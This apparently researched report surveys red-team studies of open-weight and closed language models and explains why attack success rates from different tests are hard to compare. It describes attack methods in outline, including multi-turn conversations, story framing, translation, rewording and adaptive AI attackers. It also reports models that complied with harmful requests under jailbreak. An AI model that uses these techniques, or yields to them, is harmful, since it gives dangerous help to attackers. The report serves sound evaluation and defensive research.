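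The evidence supports a narrower claim than Cisco's. Training a model to reason tends to weaken its refusals of direct requests unless the developer also trains it to refuse, and this very likely happened to the distilled models. For the full R1, too little safety training explains the result at least as well. None of these studies tested whether low cost was to blame, which would require comparing cheap and expensive versions of the same training.

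## How have later Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and other open-weight models scored?

Most of the early R1 tests covered only that model, though some included a few rivals. Several security firms have since each run one test on many models and ranked the results. Each ranking uses the same kinds of attack and the same judge for every model, so its figures are easier to compare than the 12% and 100% that two teams reported for R1. Some firms publish the share of attacks that succeeded, where lower is safer, while others publish the share that the model resisted or an index built from several measurements, where higher is safer.

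### Single messages and whole conversations

In November 2025, Chang and colleagues published Cisco's comparison of eight open-weight models from eight developers. They first sent each model 1,024 separate messages and counted the share that led to a failure, such as a harmful answer or a leaked system prompt. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to attack each model in conversations and counted how often the attacks succeeded.

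| Model | Developer | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn rate divided by single-turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
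| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

The average rose from 13.11% for single messages to 64.21% for conversations. Cisco's summary describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its own figures show a range of 1.7-fold to 8.5-fold.

Cisco says the gap arises because these models cannot maintain their safeguards over a long conversation. That probably explains much of it, but the two tests also differed in content. The single messages covered a broad mix of threats, while in the conversations Cisco pursued a separate list of 96 harmful aims. Some of those aims may have been easier to achieve than what the typical single message asked for. To measure the effect of conversation alone, Cisco would have had to pursue the same aims in both tests.

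The number of conversations is also unclear. Chang and colleagues give a total of 499 "across all models", or about 62 per model, which is too few to produce the published percentages. A rate of 92.78%, for example, needs at least 97 trials, and the eight rates together need more than 800. The team used five strategies for each of the 96 aims, which makes 480 combinations, so 499 may be the number of conversations per model. Cisco may instead have counted attacks rather than conversations, as it did in its later study of closed models, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which reports 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations.

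Success rates varied much less by strategy than by model. Each of the five strategies succeeded against Mistral Large-2 between 89% and 95% of the time, and against GPT-OSS-20b between 36% and 43% of the time. A tester using only one strategy would have ranked the models in roughly the same order.

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to the developers' priorities. They think Meta, Alibaba and Mistral concentrated on capability and left safety to the businesses that build on their models, while Google and OpenAI took more care. They cite the developers' technical reports. Those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety or security, and their models had multi-turn rates between about 80% and 93%. But Meta did describe steps against malicious retraining, yet Llama's rate was 87%. Because the comparison included only one model per developer, it cannot separate the effect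 of a company's priorities from the effects of its model's size, age or design.

Conley and Chang found that Amazon's three closed Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message attacks. For Nova Lite, the multi-turn attack success rate was about 35 percentage points lower. They also tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the multi-turn rate was about 45 points lower. If one setting can change a closed model's results that much, the settings of open-weight models deserve the same attention, because each user chooses them.

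### Why Gemma's low rate is hard to read

Gemma-3-1B had by far the lowest multi-turn rate of the eight, which Cisco attributes to Google's emphasis on safety training. Another possible explanation is the model's size. It has only 1 billion parameters, compared with 20 billion for GPT-OSS-20b, 32 billion for Qwen3-32B and 70 billion for Llama 3.3.

A conversation counted as a successful attack only if the attacker achieved the harmful aim. A very small model may lose track of a long conversation, misunderstand the attacker or produce something useless, and the judge would record a failed attack even though the model never refused. There is some reason to suspect this of Gemma, because Gemma failed on 157 of the 1,024 single messages, more than Qwen3-32B did, so it was not unusually good at recognising harmful requests.

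Small models do not always score well, however. F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff* (2026) reports that two Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, refused almost nothing and failed nearly every attack. F5 Labs, the research arm of F5, mostly tested common jailbreaks that need no long conversation, and even a tiny model can start to answer those. Google may also have trained its small model better than Alibaba trained these two.

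Reading Gemma's conversations and counting how many ended in refusal and how many in confusion could settle the question. Testing a larger Gemma 3 model would also help, because if Google's safety training explains the low rate, a larger model with similar training should also do well. Chang and colleagues list comparisons of different sizes within a family as future work. Until someone makes that comparison, the 25.86% rate is a fair result for this small model but weak evidence about the Gemma family.

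### One family name, several models

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 in two versions, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion. Each uses only 17 billion of its parameters per token. Three security companies tested both versions and disagreed on which was safer.

Protect AI's *Llama 4 Series Vulnerability Assessment* reports that more than 450 ready-made attack prompts succeeded 56.7% of the time on Scout and 49% on Maverick. 0DIN, which tests models against exploits that researchers have validated, found a wider gap. Of 1,385 attempts on each model, 864 succeeded on Scout (62%) and 639 on Maverick (46%). These were the two highest rates among the 23 models in its ranking, above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 36%.

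Lakera, another AI security company, ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Scout safer than Maverick. *Meta Llama 4 Scout Risk Report* gives Scout a risk score of 88.14, and *Meta Llama 4 Maverick Risk Report* gives Maverick 91.88, where lower is safer. Scout ranked 14th and Maverick 19th. Lakera sets each model up in a range of applications, with various system prompts, and measures whether an attacker can push it away from its intended behaviour. Maverick may be better at refusing harmful requests but slightly worse at sticking to a business's instructions, or the gap of less than four points may mean very little. More usefully, all three companies found that attacks worked on both models about half the time or more.

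Protect AI also tested Scout with Llama Guard 4, a filter that Meta published alongside the models. The filter blocked 66.2% of the attack prompts, so a business that uses it would face a different risk from the one Scout's own score suggests.

The gap between two Qwen models is much larger than the gap between the Llamas. Holistic AI's *What We Learned from Red Teaming* reports a test of about 300 harmful, borderline and neutral prompts per model. The company published each model's safe-response rate, which is the share of answers that stayed within acceptable limits, and its jailbreak resistance, which is the share of jailbreaks that failed.

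| Model | Weights | Safe-response rate | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (MiniMax) | Open | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Closed | over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | Open | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (Alibaba) | Open | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Open | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | Open | 87% | 32% |

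Qwen3-VL-32B resisted 84% of jailbreaks and QwQ-32B resisted 32%, although Alibaba made both and they are the same size. Buyers can therefore infer little about a model's resistance to jailbreaks from the Qwen name. QwQ is an earlier model built for reasoning, and the test can't separate the effect of its age from that of its training.

The safe-response rates are also much closer together than the jailbreak results. Kimi K2 gave an acceptable answer 81% of the time overall but resisted fewer than half of the jailbreaks. The overall rate includes neutral and borderline prompts, many of which even a weak model can easily answer acceptably. Holistic AI does not say how many of its 300 prompts were jailbreaks. In its earlier R1 audit, 37 of 237 were, and if the share was similar here, each resistance figure is based on about 50 prompts.

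### The same models two months later

F5 Labs ranks models monthly using the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), a score out of 100 where higher is safer. It measures resistance to common jailbreaks and to prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts new instructions into the text a model is reading. In May 2026, F5 Labs tested eight sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and in July it published new scores for four of them.

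| Qwen3.5 model, by parameters | CASI in May 2026 | CASI in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1.44 | |
| 2 billion | 1.28 | |
| 4 billion | 80.00 | 58 |
| 9 billion | 81.83 | |
| 27 billion | 88.06 | 53 |
| 35 billion | 86.68 | |
| 122 billion | 91.03 | 31 |
| 397 billion | 92.37 | 81.13 |

The May scores rose sharply between 2 and 4 billion parameters. Smaller models had almost no resistance, and above 4 billion the scores rose slowly with size. F5 Labs warns that developers increasingly put models of 1 or 2 billion parameters on phones or use them to sort requests for a larger model. A company that read about the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 but installed the 2-billion-parameter version would get a model that refuses almost nothing.

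The July scores changed the ranking of models above 2 billion parameters. The 122-billion-parameter model's score fell by 60 points between May and July, taking it from second among the eight sizes to last among the four with new scores. The 4-billion-parameter model had been the weakest of those four in May and was second in July.

A downloaded model does not change from month to month, so the Qwen3.5 scores more likely fell because the test changed. F5 Labs keeps adding attacks to its collection, including a new one in May, and a single attack that works well on a model can lower its score sharply. A change of host or settings could have a similar effect. F5 Labs says in its July article that security varied by model, version and month, but does not explain the drop.

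F5 Labs' May article interprets such swings differently. MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 86.44 in April to 57.09 in May, while most of the Claude models moved by less than 2.5 points over several months. The article treats steadiness as a quality of the model and recommends more trust in models with a long record of high scores. That advice is sensible, because a model that keeps its score as the attacks change has passed a harder test than one with a single good month. But it is not a reason to think that an open-weight model's refusals weakened between April and May.

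Among the latest flagship models, the July scores ranged from 93.08 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for xAI's Grok 4.3, both closed models, according to F5 Labs (2026). Several open-weight models scored in between, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 at 73.80 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 46.58. Open weights therefore did not separate the strong models from the weak ones in this test.

F5 Labs publishes a second figure, the Agentic Resistance Score, for models that work as agents, meaning that they carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Higher is safer here too. In July, three of the Qwen3.5 models did very well on it:

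| Qwen3.5 model, by parameters | CASI | Agentic Resistance Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 58 | 91.04 |
| 27 billion | 53 | 88.23 |
| 122 billion | 31 | 89.81 |

All three were among the ten best models on the agentic score. F5 Labs concludes that a model can withstand long, complex attacks and still be vulnerable to common ones. That may be true, but low ability could also help explain these agentic scores. The three models scored only 16% to 29% on F5's measure of general ability, while the latest flagship models scored between about 38% and 53%. An agent that cannot complete an ordinary task may also be unable to complete the attacker's task, so the attack can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Gemma's result raised the same problem.

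### A second opinion on GLM-5.2

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models the agency had evaluated. F5 Labs tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and was less favourable, scoring it well below Qwen3.5 and MiMo and mentioning it in a passage about open-weight models with "no guardrails".

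CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. It wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and sent them first directly, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed, and so less useful to an attacker. These results suggest that the model has at least some guardrails.

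The same assessment also found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws. Those tasks were not framed as openly malicious, so the model's refusals seem to have depended more on how a request sounded than on what it would achieve. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI ran the American models with their providers' filters switched on, so the comparison with them does not isolate the models.

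The CAISI and F5 Labs results for GLM-5.2 may both be correct, because the two organisations ran different tests. CAISI used public jailbreaks on a short list of requests about cyberattacks and biology. F5 Labs used a collection of attacks that changes every month, and its index takes into account how easily an attack succeeds. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, so neither result shows that GLM-5.2 is safe or unsafe in general.

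### Ready-made attacks and attackers that adapt

Developers can train chat models on public tests, and a model that has learned to refuse the published attacks may not do as well against new ones. A July 2026 study by Superagent, commissioned by the cloud company Ubicloud, tried to measure the difference. It tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra) and used the closed Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison.

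Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives each model two scores out of 100, where higher is safer. Each score averages results from five areas: refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, resisting prompt injection, protecting private data and staying faithful to a source document. The first score comes from public tests, including HarmBench. The second comes from attacks that another AI model, GLM-5.2, generated against each model, changing its approach when they failed.

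| Model | Score on public tests | Score against the adaptive attacker | Attack ideas that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.95 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.77 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.55 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.90 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

Kimi and Nemotron scored within 1.4 points of Claude on the public tests. But against the adaptive attacker, Kimi's score fell by 36 points and Nemotron's by 43, while Claude's fell by 5.

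Between the columns, however, the attacker became adaptive and the judges also began to read the model's written-out reasoning. If a model refused in its answer but worked through the harmful material in its reasoning, that counted as a pass in the public tests and a failure in the second test. Zhou and colleagues had already found R1's reasoning less safe than its answers, so judging the reasoning could by itself lower a reasoning model's score considerably. Ubicloud's figures do not show how much of the fall came from each change.

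The second score also depends on few attempts, about 12 for each model in each area, so a single success moves an area's score by about 8 points. Ubicloud warns that the score is only indicative and that another run would produce different attacks. Several of the areas have little to do with whether a model gives dangerous help. In the two that do, harmful requests and jailbreaks, the attacker succeeded with 2 of 24 ideas against Claude, 11 of 24 against Kimi, 10 of 24 against Nemotron and 18 of 24 against DeepSeek. Kimi no longer leads Nemotron when only these two areas are counted, but the gap between Claude and DeepSeek is too large to attribute to a few lucky attempts.

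Superagent left messages out of the score when a provider blocked them before the model saw them, as happened with three of Kimi's prompts. But it accessed Claude through Anthropic's own service, and it suggests, without having tested this, that safeguards around the model may explain much of Claude's advantage. Superagent also used Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did best, to help run and write the study. That is an awkward arrangement, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

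FAR.AI published its test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro two months before Ubicloud's study, which Ubicloud believed to be the first public study of the safety of these models. FAR.AI's 2026 tests found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro both refused nearly all direct requests but complied with nearly all of them under attack (Struppek and colleagues, May 2026; Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

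FAR.AI and Ubicloud both tested DeepSeek's model through DeepSeek's own API but got different results on direct requests. In the Ubicloud study, the model refused only about 70% of HarmBench's requests. The difference is probably due to the choice of requests. FAR.AI asked about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, topics on which developers are most likely to train refusals. HarmBench also covers topics such as harassment and copyright, which many developers treat less strictly.

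### The newest releases and a new index

Kimi K3.1 Pro was one of the main open-weight releases of autumn 2026. Moonshot announced the model on 24 October and said it would publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). FAR.AI published its results 16 days later.

Moonshot also said that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A jailbreak can make a model attempt something it would normally refuse, but it cannot give the model a skill it lacks. An attack success rate may not reflect this reduction in ability at all if the judge, like HarmBench's, also counts attempts that would not work. Testers would have to measure how well the jailbroken model performs on real hacking tasks to find out whether Moonshot's change made a difference.

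In December, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models on ability, speed and price, introduced a safety index. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the index, which combines four public tests with a new one for common jailbreaks. Higher scores are better.

Like Holistic AI's R1 audit, it includes harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones. A model loses points for refusing the harmless requests, although refusals of harmful requests count for more. The scores from Cisco, F5 Labs and Protect AI don't penalize overcautious refusals.

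Artificial Analysis runs each open-weight model on local machines without any filter, but tests each closed model through its developer's own service, with the developer's filters in place. The company argues that a motivated attacker would encounter the models in these forms. This is a sound way to measure how much risk a release creates, but it is less helpful to a business that plans to add its own filter to an open-weight model and wants to know which one to start with.

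The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks, weapons and child abuse. It leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. This avoids disputes like the one over civilian gun use in Arrieta and colleagues' test.

### Do model families keep the same rank?

Often they don't. Tests seldom include exactly the same models, but several pairs of families or models appear in more than one result.

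| Pair | Test | Safer of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Protect AI | Maverick |
| | 0DIN | Maverick |
| | Lakera | Scout |
| Qwen and GLM | Chang and colleagues, both tests (Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.5-Air) | GLM |
| | F5 Labs, July (Qwen3.5-397B, GLM-5.2) | Qwen |
| Kimi and DeepSeek | Holistic AI (K2, V3.2-Exp) | DeepSeek |
| | Ubicloud, both scores (K2.6, V4 Pro) | Kimi |
| Qwen and DeepSeek | Chang and colleagues, single-turn (Qwen3-32B, V3.1) | Qwen |
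| | Chang and colleagues, multi-turn (same models) | DeepSeek |
| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-122B | F5 Labs, May | 122B |
| | F5 Labs, July | 4B |

Every pair in the table changes order at least once. For Kimi and DeepSeek, and for Qwen and GLM, both the tests and the model releases differed, so the developers may have improved or neglected their safety training between releases. That cannot explain why the two Llama 4 models or the two sizes of Qwen3.5 changed order, because the testers used the same releases each time.

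Some results were consistent across tests. Excluding Gemma, the four models with the highest rates in both of Cisco's tests were Mistral Large-2, Llama 3.3, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek V3.1, though their order changed. MiniMax M2 did as well as Claude in Holistic AI's test and scored about 80 on F5's index in July, so two companies using different methods both found it fairly strong. Not every MiniMax model did as well, since M2.5 fell to 57 on F5's index in May.

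The closed Claude models finished first or joint first in the Holistic AI, F5 Labs and Ubicloud tests, although each company tested a different Claude release. No other model family in these results kept its rank as consistently. In Cisco's study of closed models, however, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate, at 2.19%, but its multi-turn rate of 11.16% was higher than the 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

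Conley and Chang warn that their ranking could change if they repeated the test or used more attacks. Small differences between models are the most likely to reverse, but the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 shows that a large lead can also disappear. For a buyer choosing between open-weight models, recent results on the exact version and size, preferably from more than one tester, are a better guide than the reputation of the model family.

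## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Within days of each other in early 2025, one team reported that R1 failed 100% of the time and another reported 12%. Later rankings put the same two Llama 4 models in opposite orders. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft have worked out when figures like these can be compared. In their medical example, 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three. This doesn't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part, because the two figures cover different lengths of time. They argue that people who compare attack success rates often make the same mistake.

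### What a rate estimates

An attack success rate describes what happened in one test, but people who quote it usually mean something broader, such as how easily anyone could get the model to help with a crime. Statisticians call the broader quantity an estimand and the figure from the test an estimate of it. Here the estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds, and it depends on four choices:

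- which harmful requests the test is supposed to represent
- the conditions of attack, such as what the attacker knows, how much effort the attacker can spend and how the model is set up
- what kind of answer would count as a success if a perfect judge read it
- how the results of several attempts at one request become a single verdict

Chouldechova and colleagues say that two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures the probability it is meant to measure. A larger test does not help if either condition fails, and a precise definition does not help if it is the wrong one. A tester could define a harmful answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate perfectly, but the result would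 have nothing to do with safety.

Whether a comparison makes sense also depends on the claim it is meant to support. The Artificial Analysis index leaves filters on only for the closed models, so it can show what an attacker would face with each model, but not which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably.

An attack success rate can depend more on the conditions of the attack than on the model. In December 2026, the evaluation company Arena published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models working as agents. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking, Kimi K3.1 Pro carried out dangerous requests in 8.4% of runs, the second-lowest rate of the 15. A month earlier, FAR.AI had found that the same model complied with nearly every request under attack. The two results are compatible because Arena replayed requests from real users without following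 up, while FAR.AI was trying to get past the model's safeguards.

### Counting retries

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of an incoherent comparison comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023. They reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an established one, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

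Huang and colleagues gave the two attacks very different numbers of chances. For the established attack, they spent a long time computing an altered version of each request, then recorded a single answer to it. For their own attack, they left the request alone and collected eight answers under each of 49 settings for how the software picks words, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring program chose the answer that looked most harmful, and the request counted as a success if the judge agreed, which is close to at-least-once scoring.

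Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to some request only once in a hundred tries. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² ≈ 0.98

With single-attempt scoring, the same request would have only a 1% chance of counting as a success, although the model is equally likely to comply on any one attempt in both cases.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the retries. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, so the settings had little effect by themselves. But the at-least-once rate rose with temperature.

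This happened because a higher temperature spreads the risk of a harmful answer over more requests. For example, in a test with two requests, a model at a low temperature might answer one harmfully 40% of the time and the other never. At a higher temperature, the rates might be 30% and 10%. The single-attempt rate is 20% in both cases. After 49 tries at each request, though, the at-least-once rate is about 50% at the low temperature and over 99% at the higher one, because even a request with a 10% chance per try will almost certainly get a harmful answer at least once.

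Retries can also make a jailbreak look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, allowing about 50 tries per request, but their baseline sent each request directly and only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31%. The best jailbreak reached 88%, though most of the 17 scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 requests directly to this model, 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. Without any jailbreak, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that their judge classified as harmful.

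Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable either, because they could not use the same judge as Chu's team. The temperature was also unusually high, but repeating a request can work at ordinary settings too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They sent 50 direct requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded on a single attempt, but when they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests got at least one answer that their strictest judge counted as harmful.

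The scoring rule also makes a large difference for current models. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to 15 models, five times per model. On average, a model complied in about 15% of runs, but it complied with 28.8% of requests in at least one of its five tries. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did worst, at 44.2% of runs and 68.3% of requests.

These results also show why testers shouldn't use the formula above to convert one kind of rate into the other. If MiniMax's five runs had been independent, with the same 44.2% chance of compliance for every request, the model would have complied at least once with about 95% of requests. The real figure was much lower because requests differ. A model may comply with some nearly every time and others almost never, and in both cases extra tries change little. Testers therefore have to measure an at-least-once rate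 by making repeated attempts.

Changing what is counted can change the rate even more. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a public competition in which 4,508 people tried to break 26 models. They succeeded in 2.8% of their 5.7 million attempts, but 26% of them (1,179 people) broke a model at least once. The same results can look reassuring or alarming, depending on which rate is quoted.

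The ranking of attacks also depends on how many tries each one gets. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, a small open-weight model. The first hides the request in a story, and it succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request. The second keeps rewording the request, and it succeeded on 64% with up to 25 answers per request. When the researchers allowed both attacks at most five answers, the story attack rose to 66% and the rewording attack fell to 16%. They caution that the rewording attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change. They recommend publishing success rates for several numbers of attempts and comparing every attack with direct requests sent equally often.

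### How judges distort the rate

Even if two tests use the same requests, attacks and scoring rule, the judge may make them incomparable. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: it can miss a harmful answer, or it can flag a harmless one. The true positive rate is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If *a* is the true success rate, then with one answer per request

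expected rate = true positive rate × *a* + false positive rate × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can give two equally vulnerable models different attack success rates. In their example, each model gives harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly but makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. The table shows this example for 100 answers from each model.

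| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers the judge flags | 38 (76%) | 45 (90%) |
| Harmless answers the judge flags | 8 (16%) | 15 (30%) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks 14 points worse, although the two models are equally vulnerable. Readers would not learn of this error from the judge's reported accuracy, because it is 80% on both models.

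A tester who knows the judge's error rates for each model can undo the damage by rearranging the formula:

*a* = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For Model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for Model B (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. People have to label a sample of each model's answers by hand to find those error rates. Testers seldom do this, and a quick test leaves little time for it.

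A judge's errors might differ between models because the models write differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who found that Claude 2.1 gave safe answers in a distinctive style, which their judges often misclassified as harmful compliance. The same study scored two other Claude models with two judges. A rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so which model appeared safer depended on the judge.

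Different attacks can mislead a judge too. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small models and scored the results with three judges. One looked only for refusal phrases, another was a trained classifier, and the third was a Qwen model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
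| Hiding the request in a story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranked first with two of the judges and last with the third. The team read 50 of Vicuna's final answers to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase-matching judge counted those answers as successes because they contained no refusal, but they gave an attacker nothing useful. The story attack shows that the judges differed in more than strictness, since the classifier found no successes where the Qwen model found 56 in 150.

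Phrase matching is the crudest method, and most recent tests use something better. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges on answers that people had already labelled. On one set of 400 answers, HarmBench's judge agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time. The best judge, JADES, agreed 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless answers. The JADES team also made that set, which may have helped their judge, but JADES also came first on a second set from another team.

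The second set was harder. It contained 330 answers, none of them an outright refusal, and people had labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The judge from a project called JailbreakBench classified 85.5% of the answers correctly, but only 64.7% of those it flagged were successes. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 answers, of which 30 were harmless, and missed 18 harmful ones. It would have reported a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out. They might not cancel out for another model, so a judge that gets the total about right on one model may still be unreliable for comparing several.

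Retries make a judge's false alarms much more damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5.8% of harmless answers, as JADES does on the first set, and a model gives ten harmless answers to the same request. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰, or about 45%. Under at-least-once scoring, one flagged answer makes the request count as a successful attack. An at-least-once rate therefore rises with the number of attempts even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

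Nguyen and colleagues' test with 100 tries per request shows how much the success rate can depend on the judge. The phrase-matching judge passed at least one answer to each of the 50 requests, a success rate of 100%. The trained classifier put the rate at 80% and the Qwen model at 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated about 42%, though this was an informal check with no fixed criteria. Some answers counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

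### Requests that are not harmful

A test can also be flawed because its list includes requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chu and colleagues meant each of their 160 requests to break the usage policies of major AI companies. But when they sent the requests directly, models answered 31% to 52% of them, and 80% to 94% in some categories.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many of these rates were high because some requests didn't violate the policies. The "adult content" category, for example, included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can answer without violating any reasonable reading of the policies. In the category on political activities, they judged that only one of the ten requests clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Chu's team had reported that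 jailbreaks succeeded over 80% of the time in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had treated this as a notable failure because OpenAI explicitly bans such uses. Since at most eight of the ten requests could violate the policy, that rate shows very little about how well the jailbreaks worked.

Harmless requests can even reverse a ranking. If a fifth of the requests on a list are harmless, a sensible model that answers those and refuses the rest gets an attack success rate of 20%. A model that refuses everything gets 0% and looks safer.

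Even when every request on a list is harmful, the attack success rate depends on the mix of subjects. In Arena's test, the models complied with 18.9% of requests about fraud and 11.6% of those about cyberattacks. If another tester used the same models and methods but a larger share of fraud requests, the overall rates would be higher. The two sets of rates would not be comparable, although neither mix is wrong.

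Records in AVID, a public database of AI failures, show how much a single model's result can depend on the choice of test. On 20 February 2026, AVID received reports on Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a Moonshot model hosted by Together AI. The tester had used Garak, a program that runs ready-made sets of attacks called probes. The model passed 3 of 60 attempts (5.0%) on a probe that disguises harmful requests by breaking up and rearranging the text (AVID, 2026). A separate AVID record shows that it passed 23 of 25 attempts (92.0%) on a probe that uses a program to write messages meant to draw out toxic language.

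Both records had the same model, host and reporting date, so nothing suggests that Kimi became safer between them. The two probes used different requests, attacks and judges. Depending on the probe, someone could truthfully write that Kimi K2 fails 95% of the time or passes 92% of the time. Averaging the two results would be no more meaningful, because a third probe could move the average almost anywhere. The pass rate on the disguise probe also depended slightly on the judge, since one automatic judge passed 3 of the 60 answers and a second passed 4.

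Tests can differ in these ways even when they share a name. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard lists a "HarmBench" score for each model. To get it, Stanford sends the harmful requests directly and has its own classifier grade the replies. In the original test, Mazeika and colleagues used jailbreaks and their own judge. A model could therefore do very well on Stanford's version and very badly on the original.

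### Tests that need no comparison

These objections do not apply to red teaming meant only to find failures rather than measure how often they occur. A single successful jailbreak proves that a failure exists. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that their argument does not apply to such tests, which can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for. Kela's early jailbreaks of R1, for example, remain proof of a failure whatever rate a later test found.

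This is a good defence of the tests, but not of most headlines about them. One example is enough to show that researchers got R1 to help with ransomware, but claiming that R1 is less safe than o1 requires a valid comparison. Showing that a model can fail also does little to help a buyer choose, because testers with enough time can jailbreak nearly any model.

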